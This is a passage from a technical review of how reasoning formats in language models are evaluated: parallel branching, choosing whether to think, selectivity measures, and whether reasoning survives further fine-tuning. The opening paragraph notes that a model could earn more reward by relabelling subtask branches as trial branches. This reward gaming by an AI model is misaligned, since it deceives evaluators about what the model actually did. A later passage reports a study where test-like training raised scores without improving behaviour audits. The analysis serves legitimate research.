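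Parason also tests whether the two branch types matter in training. Zhang and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for placing more of its text in either subtask branches or trial branches. They tested each reward at three strengths, with and without a penalty for long responses. In all six matched pairs, the model rewarded for trials was more accurate, by 0.2 to 1.2 points on average over four benchmarks. The team concludes that trial rewards improve accuracy while subtask rewards reduce latency. But the subtask runs were hardly faster. Without the penalty, their longest path averaged 14,500 tokens, compared with 14,400 for the trial runs, and with the penalty it averaged 12,500, compared with 12,700. The reward also depends on which tag the model writes, so a model could earn more by relabelling subtasks as trials, and ruling that out would require reading the branches.

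Untagged exploration also complicates the comparisons in the previous section. The plain-RL model in the original Parallel-R1 experiments had a trigger rate of 0%, but it may well have tried several approaches in ordinary prose. If so, its scores are a baseline for reasoning without tags, and the gap between the two models doesn't measure the value of exploring alternatives.

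## Switching the format on and off

A model that branches mostly on easy problems will score higher when it branches even if the branches do nothing, as in the earlier hypothetical example. Conversely, a model that saves branching for hard problems may score lower when it branches, even if the branches correct many solutions that would otherwise fail.

In both cases, the difficulty of a problem affects the decision to branch as well as the chance of a right answer. Let $Y_1$ be a model's accuracy on a problem with branching and $Y_0$ its accuracy without. The gap between its branching and sequential responses is then

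$$A_b - A_s = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{branched}] + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{branched}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{sequential}]\big).$$

The part in large brackets measures the selection problem, which is how much easier the branched problems were to begin with. Ordinary benchmark results can't separate this from the effect of branching, because they don't show how the branching responses would have turned out without branches.

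The same problem arises in models that choose between writing a long chain of reasoning before the answer (thinking mode) and writing only a short solution (no-thinking mode). Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* and found that its no-thinking responses were consistently more accurate than its thinking ones. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to choose the right mode, but it used no-thinking mode mostly on easier problems, where either mode would have scored well. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter version that always thought scored 90.6%, while one that never did scored 75.1%.

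Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) interpreted a similar pattern more carefully in *Thinkless*. The accuracy of their model's long responses fell late in training, and they attributed the drop to the model by then sending harder problems to thinking mode.

### A measure of selectivity

A cleaner design is to run each problem several times in each of three conditions, with the format forced on, forced off, or left to the model. For a branching model, the experimenter can force the format on by writing the opening tag into the response, and force it off by blocking that tag.

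Let $a_1(x)$ and $a_0(x)$ be the accuracy on problem $x$ with the format on and off, and let $d(x) = a_1(x) - a_0(x)$ be the gain from forcing it on. Let $r(x)$ be the trigger rate on that problem when the model is free to choose. Assume that a response which branches unprompted does as well as a forced one on the same problem, and that the same holds for sequential responses. The model's accuracy when free is then

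$$r(x)\,a_1(x) + (1 - r(x))\,a_0(x) = a_0(x) + r(x)\,d(x).$$

Averaged over problems, its gain over never branching is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,d] = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \mathrm{Cov}(r, d).$$

The product of the means is the accuracy the model would gain by branching at random at the same overall rate. The covariance measures selectivity as the points of accuracy the model gains by choosing where to branch.

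Statisticians use the same quantity to judge rules that decide who gets a treatment. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, proposed comparing such a rule with one that treats the same share of people at random. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, expressed the difference between the two as the covariance between the rule and each person's benefit.

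Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and branching lowers accuracy by 2 points on the easy ones and raises it by 10 on the hard ones. The mean of $d$ is then 4.

| When the model branches | Trigger rate (%) | Gain over never branching | Gain from random branching at that rate | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time on every problem | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only on hard problems | 50 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
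| Always | 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Always on easy problems, half the time on hard ones | 75 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The first two models have the same trigger rate, but one gains 2 points and the other 5. The model that always branches gains 4 points, but it shows no selectivity because $r$ never varies. The same is true of NPR, which has a trigger rate of 100%.

The last model is worse than chance at choosing when to branch, but still does better than it would by never branching. A model that branched on only a fifth of the hard problems would choose better but gain less (1 point). Imai and Li therefore compare each rule with random treatment at the same rate. Li and Imai add that the covariance can be largest when the rate is near 50%.

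Under the same assumption, the experimenter can calculate the covariance without precise values of $d$ for individual problems. It equals the model's accuracy when free to choose whether to use the format, minus a weighted average of its accuracies when forced to use it and forced not to. The overall trigger rate is the weight on the forced-on accuracy. Multiverse-32B's trigger rate varies between benchmarks, and an experimenter could use these four numbers to determine whether the choices behind that variation raise accuracy.

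Selectivity matters only if $d$ varies between problems, and there is some evidence that it would. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts at a problem with attempts that each build on the last. Across 167 coding questions, the advantage of independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash was largest on the hard ones. The attempts were complete solutions rather than branches within a response, so the gain from a branching format could follow a different pattern.

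### When "off" isn't off

The assumption about forced responses can fail in several ways. A forced tag may make the model open a branching block where there is nothing to split into branches, which makes branching look less useful than it is. If a model branches only when it gets stuck, it will branch in its worst attempts at a problem, so its spontaneous branching responses may score lower than forced ones.

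The opposite error is likely for a model like NPR, which was trained almost entirely on tagged responses. Blocking the tags could lower its accuracy because it was rarely trained to write without them. The sequential models that Wu and colleagues trained as controls avoid this problem, but they differ from NPR in training as well as format.

A model may also keep using the strategy after the format is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, using 11,394 tokens on average, and 24% in no-thinking mode, using 4,062. The no-thinking responses are long for a mode meant to skip reasoning, and the paper concludes that hybrid thinking models only partly suppress it.

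Training can make this worse. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B further RL in no-thinking mode only. Its no-thinking accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. They conclude that much of the gain came from reasoning that the model already used in thinking mode, where it had scored 74% before the training. The gap between that score and its no-thinking accuracy fell from 57 points to 31. Because the model had started to do more of its thinking in no-thinking mode, the smaller gap doesn't show that thinking had become less useful.

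A model can keep exploring in ordinary prose when its branch tags are blocked, so forcing the format on and off measures only the effect of the tagged format.

### A task with a known best strategy

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built an arithmetic task in which the best strategy depends on the type of problem. The numbers run from 0 to 10, wrap around, and are written as arbitrary symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps, such as adding 3, and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

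Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits evaluation. On an inversion problem, it requires carrying an unknown through every step and solving an equation at the end. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from last to first, which suits inversion.

They fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with 2 to 5 steps. One saw only forward solutions and another only backward ones. For the mixed version, they picked a strategy at random for each problem. All three then went through RL on problems with 6 to 9 steps, with a reward for correct answers alone. The single-strategy versions can stand in for forced modes, although they are separately trained models:

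| Version after RL | Evaluation (%) | Inversion (%) | Mean of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 99.3 | 11.0 | 55.2 |
| Backward only | 11.6 | 96.0 | 53.8 |
| Mixed | 97.1 | 94.1 | 95.6 |

Choosing between these two strategies at random would give an average of about 54%, so the mixed model gains about 41 points by choosing well. After SFT it still picked a strategy more or less at random, and it learned to pick the right one within about 40 steps of RL.

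Choosing a strategy and carrying it out turned out to be separate skills. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL on the short problems instead, the mixed model scored 91.5% on long evaluation problems but only 32.2% on long inversion problems. The low score could reflect poor execution rather than poor choices, because the backward-only model scored 25.6% on inversion after the same training.

They also varied the share of evaluation problems in RL. When it was 50%, 75% or 90%, the share of forward solutions closely matched it. A model can therefore use one strategy in 90% of its responses and still be highly selective, if 90% of the problems call for it.

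This is the clearest demonstration that RL can teach a model to match strategies to problems, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Using the wrong strategy lowers the score by about 85 points, whereas the reported benefits of branching are a few points at most, so a reward for correct answers would take much longer to teach a model when to branch. The two problem types also end with different questions, one asking for the result and the other for $x$. The model could choose a strategy from that wording alone, because in this setup it always indicates the better one.

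### Parallel searches in code

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Execution for Efficient Code Localization* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies FuseSearch, a model that looks for the files and functions a programmer needs to change to resolve a reported issue. FuseSearch runs several searches at once.

They came close to a forced switch when they gave the same untrained models either parallel or sequential prompts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, parallel searching raised the file score from 72.5 to 82.7 and the function score from 55.3 to 57.6. Each score combines how many of the right items the model found with how many of its suggestions were right. With Kimi-K2, both scores rose by about 3 points. These averages estimate the mean of $d$, but not how $d$ varies between issues.

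The SFT examples came from a teacher model instructed to make 2 to 8 searches per turn. The resulting model searched broadly at every stage. After RL, it started broadly and then narrowed quickly. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the average number of searches fell from 3.6 to 2.2, while the file score rose from 78.9 to 84.7. In the 30-billion-parameter version, the average stayed at 3.4 and the file score rose by 2 points.

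Xu, Xiao and colleagues call this adaptive parallelism, but a fixed habit of starting broadly and then narrowing would produce the same average curve. The reward also directly encouraged narrowing, because part of it depended on the share of each search's results that was new, and later searches are more likely to repeat earlier ones. To test whether the model is selective, the researchers could force a broad or a narrow search at the same point in the same issue and check whether the model's own choice tends to be the better one.

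### Choosing whether to think

Models that choose between thinking and no-thinking modes provide more data, because their developers usually report how often the models use thinking mode on each benchmark. Two of the models below come from *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and another from *When to Continue Thinking* (2025). The figures are the percentage of responses in thinking mode.

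| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, 1.5B | 13.1 | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| AdaptThink, 7B | 0.4 | 23.4 | 93.7 |
| Thinkless, 1.5B | 13.3 | 51.6 | 100.0 |
| *When to Continue Thinking*, 7B | 0.3 | not reported | 81.5 |
| Xu, Xie and colleagues, 7B, after SFT | not reported | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| Xu, Xie and colleagues, 7B, after RL | not reported | 22.4 | 87.5 |

After SFT, Xu, Xie and colleagues' model thought in slightly more than half of its responses on each benchmark. Its training set had equal numbers of thinking and no-thinking solutions, and nothing in it indicated which problems needed thinking. RL then made the rate of thinking differ greatly between the benchmarks. *ARM2* (2025), which covers a model with several reasoning formats, also reports that SFT alone didn't teach the model to choose among them.

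SFT can partly teach a model when to use thinking mode if the training examples demonstrate the choice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues built a training set in which each problem appeared only in the mode, thinking or no-thinking, that had worked better on it, with ties going to no-thinking. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this set used thinking mode in 35% of its responses on MATH500 and 90% on the AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned no sensible pattern and used thinking mode most often on GSM8K, the easiest set.

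AdaptThink comes close to rewarding selectivity as defined above. Its RL reward adds a bonus $\delta$ to every no-thinking response, so thinking earns a higher reward only where it raises accuracy by more than $\delta$. The bonus also makes the model skip thinking more often overall. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped thinking in 0.2% of its AIME responses. With a bonus of 0.1, it skipped thinking in 83.5%, and its AIME accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%.

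It is harder to establish whether these choices improve accuracy, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues report scores with the mode forced only for the original models, and RL changed more than the choice of mode. On GSM8K, the trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking 99.6% of the time and scored 91.0%, compared with 85.1% for the original model in no-thinking mode. The 0.4% of responses that used thinking can account for at most 0.4 points of this 5.9-point gain, so nearly all of it came from better no-thinking responses.

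Fang and colleagues included a router that picks a mode at random. On MATH500, it used the thinking mode on 47.9% of problems and scored 76.1%, while Thinkless used it on 51.6% and scored 81.8%. This is nearly the comparison that Imai and Li recommend, but the router apparently used models without Thinkless's RL training, so some of Thinkless's lead may come from better responses rather than better choices of mode.

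*ARM* (2025) compares formats a model chose itself with the same formats imposed by instruction. Direct answers were 4.7 points more accurate when the model chose them. But a model that answered directly only on easy questions would show the same gap, so this comparison also has the selection problem.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest to the forced design in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*. They sampled responses to each prompt in both modes, scored them to find the better mode, and measured how often the model chose that mode on its own. If the modes were about equal, the one with the shorter response counted as better. This measure treats all wrong choices alike, whether they lower the score by 1 point or 50, while the covariance gives more weight to those that lower it more. If the modes tie on most prompts, a model that never thinks would also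 score well.

### Collapse to one mode

Plain RL often leaves a model with only one mode. When Fang and colleagues used standard GRPO, the number of long responses fell below 10 within 120 steps, with 1,024 responses sampled per step. They attribute this to the way GRPO averages over tokens. The model chooses its mode with its first token, which gets a weight of $1/(T+1)$ in a response with $T$ further tokens. If short responses have 500 tokens and long ones 10,000, the choice of short mode gets about 20 times the weight of the choice of long mode. Their version of GRPO gives the first token a fixed weight instead.

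The starting models in *AdaptThink* always used thinking before answering, so plain GRPO had no direct answers to reward. Zhang, Lin and colleagues solved this by making half of the training responses use thinking and half skip it. In *ARM*, plain GRPO led the model to use its longest format on every task. *ARM2* attributes such collapses to GRPO favouring the format with the highest accuracy, which makes the model less likely to try the others.

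A trigger rate near 0% or 100% is weak evidence about whether a format helps, because the model may have stopped sampling the alternative during training before it could learn where that alternative works.

### Difficulty or appearance

After RL, thinking rates rise with difficulty, but thinking doesn't necessarily help on a hard problem. If a model fails a problem in both modes, $d$ is zero. Thinkless thinks on every AIME problem and scores only 27%, so thinking probably makes no difference on many of them. The model in *When2Think* (2026) also thinks on every problem in the 2024 and 2025 contests, so neither model shows that it can think selectively within those contests.

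The models may also be recognizing the dataset. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the problems often use stock phrases to ask for them, while GSM8K problems are short stories about everyday quantities. A model could learn to think whenever it sees contest wording, without judging how hard the problem is.

Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. On MATH500, the thinking share in *When2Think* rises steadily from about 20% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to over 70% at the hardest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found the same trend, as did Xu, Xie and colleagues. The levels may still differ in wording and length, but they are harder to tell apart than two datasets.

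The evidence from models that work with images is weaker. *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) describes a model that favours slow thinking on two mathematics benchmarks and mixes fast and slow thinking more evenly elsewhere. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) gives examples of a model that skips thinking when extracting text from documents and thinks when analysing them. The type of task alone could explain either pattern.

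AdaptThink's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, give more reason for doubt. For the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, thinking raised accuracy by about 15 points on both MMLU and the AIME. But the trained model skipped thinking on 16% of MMLU questions and 40% of AIME problems. The trained 7-billion-parameter model also skipped thinking on 16% of MMLU questions, although it is far more accurate on MMLU than the smaller model. One explanation is that both models think by default when the question format is unfamiliar. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because averages can hide differences between individual questions.

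A model that has to choose a format before it starts reasoning can hardly avoid relying partly on how the problem looks. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) finds this choice much harder than deciding when to stop reasoning that has already begun. Multiverse can open a block partway through a solution, so it has more information when it chooses.

Rewording problems would help show whether a model's thinking depends on how a problem looks or on how much thinking improves the answer. If the model thinks much less on an AIME problem rewritten as a schoolbook story, with the same numbers and the same solution, it is probably responding to the wording. An experimenter could also give the same problems to two models that benefit from thinking on different ones, and check whether each model thinks more often on the problems where thinking helps it.

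## Removing the prompt, changing the task and training further

Rewording a problem tests whether a model reacts to how the problem looks. Researchers can also test whether the model still uses what it learned after they remove the instruction to do so from the prompt, change the task, or train the model further on something else.

### Testing without the instruction

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, trained two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models to reason about social situations in three labelled stages. The models describe what is visible (perception), interpret what is going on (situation), and decide which answer best fits social conventions (norm). GPT-5.2 wrote the training examples. The team gave it the right answer to each question and required its reasoning to end with that answer. They rejected examples that had the stages out of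 order or used words for thoughts and feelings in the perception stage.

Park and colleagues then tested the trained models with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention the stages. They report gains of 2.3 to 7.6 points on two benchmarks, VAGUE and M³CoT. The VAGUE questions are about what a speaker means by an ambiguous remark, and the questions taken from M³CoT cover social science and everyday social knowledge. Park and colleagues conclude that the models had internalized the three-stage reasoning, not just its format.

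The test can't separate format compliance from a learned reasoning strategy, because it removes only one cue. Each model was trained on one benchmark and tested on held-out questions from it, so the question type was itself a cue. A model that has seen only staged answers to VAGUE questions will probably write the stages whenever it sees another one. The paper doesn't report how often the stages still appeared.

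The most important missing control is a model trained on the same questions and answers without any reasoning. Training on 1,173 VAGUE questions could teach a model what kind of answer is scored as correct, whatever form the examples take. A second control should be trained on ordinary, unstaged GPT-5.2 reasoning that leads to the same answers. If the model trained on staged reasoning outperformed both, the stages would probably be the cause.

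The M³CoT results suggest that much of the gain came from practice. When Park's team prompted the untrained Qwen2.5-VL model to use the stages, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 54.8%. After training on staged examples, it scored 58.8% with the ordinary prompt. Training may have taught the model to use the stages better, but that explanation needs more evidence than practice does, because the stages lowered accuracy before training.

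This model's gains are also small for tests of this size. Its VAGUE score rose from 38.52% to 43.12%, a gain of 4.6 points, although the paper reports 5.6. The test set has 253 questions, so the margin of error on a single score is about 6 points. The starting score can't come from those 253 questions, since 97 right answers would give 38.34% and 98 would give 38.74%. That score equals the model's score on all 1,677 VAGUE questions, so the comparison probably uses different questions before and after training.

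Zheng and colleagues also removed the prompt with instructions on when and how their Parallel-R1 model should branch. Mean accuracy fell from 48.9 to 47.1. It fell by 2 to 4 points on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH, but rose from 19.2 to 20.4 on AIME 2025. They write that detailed instructions "during training" help the model understand the reasoning process rather than just memorize output patterns.

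That wording suggests they retrained the model without the instructions, but they don't say whether they also changed the test prompt. If they retrained it, the result is about how to teach branching, not whether a trained model still branches without the instructions. They report no trigger rate for this version, so it may have branched as often as before or not at all. The 1.8-point drop is also smaller than the change in the model's lead over plain RL when Qian and colleagues repeated the training.

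Multiverse-32B offers a cleaner comparison, because Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt. Their "Multiverse-32B-zero" is the same model tested without the phrase "in parallel", whereas NPR-Zero is a separately trained model. The test is also fairly demanding, because the shorter prompt matches the model's sequential training examples.

The model still branched without the phrase, but less on the AIME than on tasks with shorter responses. Adding the phrase on the AIME should raise accuracy if the model had failed to carry a useful strategy over to long responses, but leave accuracy unchanged or lower it if the model branched less because branching doesn't help on long problems. Checking this on individual problems would require many responses per problem, since the phrase changes only a small part of the text.

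### Changing the task

A familiar type of problem may trigger a trained format even without an instruction. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of arithmetic with altered rules, makes the problems less familiar. For example, if + meant multiplication, 3 + 4 would be 12, and a model that relied on ordinary arithmetic would wrongly answer 7. Fine-tuning on some altered rules rarely carried over to others.

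A model that had learned to set aside ordinary arithmetic and follow the rules it was given should also have improved on new rules. The results suggest that the model learned particular rules, or particular kinds of answer, rather than a general method. In Ren and colleagues' Countdown experiment, by contrast, training on a number game improved a model's performance in mathematics and science. One likely reason for the difference is that Countdown solutions demonstrate trial and error, which is useful in other tasks, whereas knowing one altered rule doesn't help with the next.

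Format can transfer even when accuracy transfers poorly. A model could apply the layout of its training solutions to a problem with a new rule, fill it in with ordinary arithmetic, and get the wrong answer.

Anthropic saw a related pattern when it trained models on how to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. Scores on that test improved, but the models did no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, rather than to face them itself, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. This is only a parallel, because behaving well is different from solving problems, but it shows that a test resembling the training data can overstate what a model has learned.

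Park and colleagues could run a stricter test with their existing models by testing the VAGUE-trained model on M³CoT and the M³CoT-trained model on VAGUE. If the stages appeared in the answers without raising accuracy, only the layout would have transferred.

### When later training removes the reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a finished reasoning model on ordinary questions and answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how this affects four small models that normally write their reasoning in a tagged block before they answer. They fine-tuned the models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each answer contained an explanation, but the reasoning block before it was either empty or missing, depending on the version of the data.

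They call reasoning valid if the block is complete, has some content, and can be separated from the answer. The share of valid responses is therefore a trigger rate with a strict counting rule. They also measured accuracy over the valid responses alone. The table gives results on 256 grade-school problems from GSM8K, before and after the chemistry training:

| Model and chemistry data | Valid reasoning (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when reasoning is valid (%) |
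|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, empty block | 98.4 → 60.2 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 96.8 → 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no block | 98.4 → 96.3 | 95.3 → 96.3 | 96.8 → 97.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, no block | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 96.9 → 92.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B, no block | 93.8 → 58.6 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 89.2 → 76.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B, empty block | 93.8 → 100.0 | 85.9 → 70.1 | 89.2 → 70.1 |

For Qwen3-8B with empty blocks, the rate of valid reasoning fell to 60%, but accuracy was 98% when valid reasoning appeared. Twist and colleagues treat this pattern as the typical sign of a model that can still reason but does so less often.

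Even if the model kept reasoning only on easier problems, its accuracy on those problems can't have fallen much. It got only about 12 of the 256 problems wrong before the chemistry training. If it later stopped reasoning on all 12, its accuracy on the problems where it still reasoned would have fallen only from 100% to 98.4%. But the 98% doesn't show whether the model could still reason through the other 40% if it started.

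The drop in accuracy also has less to do with skipped reasoning than it seems. In 21.7% of responses the model left the block empty, and in 18.2% it stopped before completing its reasoning. The incomplete responses appear to score zero, since accuracy in the table for Olmo-3-7B, which left 55% of its reasoning incomplete, equals the contribution of its valid responses alone. If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, its accuracy after an empty block was

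$$\frac{79.5 - 0.602 \times 98.4}{0.217} \approx 93\%.$$

Qwen3-8B therefore did almost as well with an empty block as with a full one, perhaps because it wrote its reasoning in the answer, as the chemistry examples did. Accuracy fell by 15.8 points, nearly all of it because of incomplete reasoning, whose share rose by 16.6 points.

On the chemistry questions, the same model's rate of valid reasoning fell from 73% to zero while its accuracy rose from 29% to 54%. The empty block also spread unevenly to other subjects, appearing in more than a fifth of GSM8K responses but only 0.4% of responses to coding problems. A layout learned in one subject can appear in another where it has no benefit.

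When Twist's team left the empty block in the chemistry data but excluded it from the training loss, Qwen3-8B still produced valid reasoning in 99.8% of GSM8K responses. The chemistry answers were the same, so most of the collapse on GSM8K must have come from training the model to reproduce an empty block, even though its tags are only a few tokens.

With empty blocks in its training data, Llama-R1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Its rate of valid reasoning on GSM8K, which measures format compliance, rose to 100%, but its accuracy fell by almost 16 points. For Olmo-3-7B, a looser rule that counted only opening tags would have missed the problem, because the prompt template writes the opening tag and the count would be 100% before and after training.

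### Opening the block for the model

When a model no longer starts reasoning on some problems, an experimenter can test whether it still can by starting the reasoning for it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, did this with the forced-on condition from the previous section, writing the opening tag of the reasoning block into each response.

Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which solves about 95% of the test problems when it reasons first, and trained copies of it on the model's own correct solutions to other problems. The training could therefore teach it little new mathematics. One copy, the drilled model, was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another was trained on 4,480 solutions once each. A third was trained on the same problems as the drilled model, just as often, but with a new solution each time.

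After training, all three copies opened the reasoning block in every response, up from 39% of responses for the base model. Accuracy rose from 75% to about 95% when the reasoning tag wasn't forced, but was about 95% both before and after training when it was. The 20-point gain came from the model reasoning more often, not from reasoning better.

Sheikh then trained each copy further on data unrelated to mathematics. The mildest stage was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher stages used only 20 updates, at three times the learning rate, on the same kind of instructions or on puzzles with bare answers. The figures are accuracies with the block opened for the model:

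| Model | Before (%) | After one pass (%) | After harsh instruction training (%) | After harsh answer-only training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no reasoning training | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Repeated solutions (drilled) | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Many solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The trigger rate shows none of these differences. Before the later training, all three trained copies reasoned in every response. After the harsh instruction training, none of the models opened the reasoning block without help. The drilled model was 9.7 points less accurate than the one that saw each solution once when both answered freely, and 35.4 points less accurate when the block was opened for them.

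The drilled model had lost more than the habit of starting, but what it had lost could still have been another habit rather than an ability. After the harsh answer-only training, about half of its responses ended within 100 tokens even though the block was open. Appending "Wait" when it stopped too early raised its accuracy only from 22.5% to 26.1%, compared with a rise from 59.3% to 71.7% after the harsh instruction training. Under a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, the answer-only model's limited recovery counted as loss of the ability.

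Brief retraining overturned that conclusion. Let $a_0$ be the drilled model's accuracy after a harsh stage, $a_k$ its accuracy after $k$ updates of new reasoning training, and $a^*$ the accuracy, after the same harsh stage, of the model that saw each solution once. The share of the gap that has closed is

$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a^* - a_0}.$$

After the harsh instruction training, five updates on worked mathematics closed 98% of the gap. Those updates might have taught the model some mathematics, so Sheikh also retrained it on reasoned responses to general chat prompts, which contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these responses closed 98% of the gap after the instruction stage and 97% after the answer-only stage, so the model must have kept its mathematical ability through both stages.

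Together, the two studies suggest how to interpret a change after later training:

| Model reasons unprompted | Accuracy with the block opened | Effect of brief retraining on the format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less often | Unchanged | Not needed | It lost the habit of starting |
| Less often | Lower | Accuracy recovers | It lost the habit of starting and of carrying on |
| Less often | Lower | Accuracy stays low | It lost some of the ability |
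| As often as before | Lower | Accuracy stays low | It kept the format but reasons less well |

Qwen3-8B's GSM8K results could fit either of the first two rows, and Twist and colleagues didn't open the block on the problems where the model left it empty. Llama-R1-8B with empty blocks seems to match the last row, but nobody has tried retraining it.

### Why survival is an imperfect test

All the models could reason equally well beforehand, and the drilled model's ability returned within a few updates. Its weakness may come partly from the mechanics of training, so it is not clear evidence that the drilled model had memorized a format while the others had learned a strategy.

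Sheikh trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the fixed weights of the base model. It changes each weight matrix by a product $UV$ of two smaller matrices. A later update changes this product by approximately

$$U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V,$$

so the same steps $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ have a larger effect when $U$ and $V$ are already large. Repeating the same solutions had made $U$ about twice as large as in the model that saw each solution once. After five updates of the harsh instruction training, the drilled model's weights had moved 2.4 times as far.

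If large adapter weights cause part of the damage, starting with a new adapter should help. When Sheikh merged the old adapter into the base weights and trained a new one, the pass of everyday instructions did not harm the drilled model. The model still lost 9 points in the harsh instruction training, compared with 36 when training continued on the old adapter. Large adapter weights can therefore explain only some of the damage. In four versions of the experiment with different sets of repeated solutions, the extra loss in that stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, so its size is hard to predict.

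An ability can also survive because the base model had it before format training. In another experiment, Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, a task on which it had solved only 0.2% of problems. The copy that saw each worked solution once reached 66.3%, and the one that saw repeated solutions reached 37.9%. The harsh instruction training wiped out the skill in every copy, including one that saw a new solution at each visit. The procedure the model learned in training was easier to lose than the mathematical reasoning that survived in the main experiment, which the base model could already do.

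Branching models need a test of this kind too. The closest so far is the scaffold experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but they kept training the model on mathematics, so branching could have fallen because the reward changed rather than because the model forgot. An experimenter could instead fine-tune NPR on everyday instructions and measure its trigger rate on the AIME, then supply the opening tag and measure its accuracy. The experiment should also test NPR's starting model with its usual sequential reasoning. That model could already solve nearly half of the AIME 2025 problems without branching, so a good score from NPR after the forced tag might come from the older ability.

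## Altering the reasoning text

The experiments described so far changed whether a format appeared. Researchers can also change the content while keeping the format, or change the format while keeping the content, either in the training examples or in a response the model has already written.

### Training on damaged reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long, correct mathematics solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged solutions, altering either the content of individual steps or how the steps followed from each other. Accuracy in the table is the mean over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

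| Training solutions | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

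Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning is critical, while the content of individual steps has "minimal impact". The scores with random digits don't support the second half of that. If a share $c$ of the digits is replaced at random, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$1 - c + \frac{c}{10}.$$

At 70% corruption, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7%. The correct digit is still the most likely, so a model can learn the right arithmetic from these solutions. At 100% corruption, all ten digits are equally likely, and accuracy falls to 2.7%, far below the starting model's.

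Damage to content and damage to structure are also hard to compare. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as randomizing 70% of the digits, but it is unclear which change is larger. Replacing steps with ones from other problems damages both content and structure. Small differences in the table may be noise, since removing 20% of the keywords lowered the score slightly more (to 62.3) than removing all of them.

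Shuffling every step is the cleanest test of structure, because it keeps all the content. The model trained on shuffled solutions was no more accurate than the starting model, although it wrote longer responses than the model trained on undamaged solutions and used more words like "wait". More than 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively", even though no other approach had come before it.

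### Reasoning about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on reasoning text unrelated to the problem. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each normal training example contained a maze, a log of the A* search algorithm exploring it, and the correct path. In the swapped version, the log came from a different maze. They also fine-tuned the pre-trained model Qwen3-8B on logs written out in English.

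| Model and test mazes | Solutions only (%) | Correct logs (%) | Swapped logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, loop-free mazes as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model, loop-free mazes with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
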